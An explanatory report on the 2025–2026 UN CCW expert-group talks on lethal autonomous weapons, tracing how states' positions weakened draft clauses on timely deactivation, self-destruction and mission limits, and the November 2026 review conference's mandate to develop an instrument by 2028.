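Under the 18 December 2025 draft from the CCW expert group (GGE on LAWS), states should ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" contain mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. Because of the "or", a drone with no communications link could satisfy the clause with a timer that destroys or deactivates it. The draft also called for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks, and for a defined perimeter.

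The group held the last session of its three-year mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and several governments tried to change these measures:

| Delegation | Position on stopping and limiting the weapon |
|---|---|
| United States | Replace "in a timely manner" with deactivation, where feasible, once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose. Add measures, where feasible, to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement |
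| China | Include deactivation and self-destruction during development "as needed". Keep limits on target types but drop those on duration and area |
| Israel | Treat all the measures as optional tools |
| United Arab Emirates | Keep timely deactivation as an important safeguard |
| ICRC | Treat all the measures as a required minimum. Restrict targets to military objectives by nature and restore the limit on the number of attacks |

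The American delegate argued that the laws of war set no general time limits for operating weapons, and took the alternative wording from Article 6(3) of the mines protocol. The proposal was broader than the December clause in one respect, because it covered intervening in a particular engagement as well as shutting down the weapon, but it was weaker because it applied only to the extent feasible. The United States said that a responsible chain of command, an assessment of expected effects and measures to limit civilian harm were always necessary, but that neutralizing a weapon or intervening in its operation was sometimes not feasible. On that view, a government could field a munition without an abort link on the grounds that jamming made one impractical.

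"Military purpose" is also a much looser limit than a number of minutes. A commander could say that a munition served its purpose as long as there might be an enemy truck in the area.

The ICRC pointed out that the measures set no fixed maximum area or duration, so making them compulsory would still leave commanders considerable freedom. Its proposed restriction on targets might not have ruled out the truck-park attack, because the ICRC's own commentary on Additional Protocol I lists military transports among objectives by nature. But the munition's profile fitted any heavy truck, including civilian ones, so the restriction would have prevented the launch only if it applied to everything that fits the profile, not just to the army trucks the commander had in mind. Norway and Nigeria joined the ICRC in asking for a limit on the number of attacks. The chair had removed this limit, and Denmark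 welcomed the removal. Norway saw the limit as a practical way to require a new authorization after a set number of attacks.

On 3 September the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft. According to a later United Nations transcript, he had deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and related issues because some delegations would not accept "shall" and a weaker verb might dilute existing law. He moved the paragraphs on human control, including the list of measures, to informal talks that evening. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

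Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on late changes that weakened the text. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Armenia had welcomed safeguards on reliability in the draft of 3 September, so delegations must have removed them within about a day. Given the M85's record, leaving out reliability seems a serious omission from any text about weapons that are supposed to stop themselves.

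The deactivation clause of December 2025 may not have survived into the final report. Human Rights Watch does not mention it in its account of the result. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair later told a preparatory meeting that the report includes measures for exercising "control and human judgment", but did not mention deactivation. At least part of the list was still there shortly before adoption, because another United Nations transcript records Türkiye referring to a measure on mission parameters. The authoritative text is the final report, listed by the UN disarmament office, UNODA (2026), as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

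Even if states agreed on a clause, it would not yet be law. Türkiye stated for the record that the elements create no new obligations and do not require constant direct human control. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but wanted to start negotiating from what remained.

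Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing international law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Russia could then treat choosing a petrol station before launch as enough control over a Molniya.

Before the review conference of 16 to 20 November, Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch called for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

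The conference gave the expert group a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument by 2028. According to A News, the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a weaker verb, which Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives as "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference did not agree on an immediate negotiating mandate. It still wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

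The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a binding protocol. Whether a munition must have an abort link may depend on a few words. "Timely" deactivation would be hard to achieve for a drone that nobody can contact, but deactivation "to the extent feasible" might require nothing of it.
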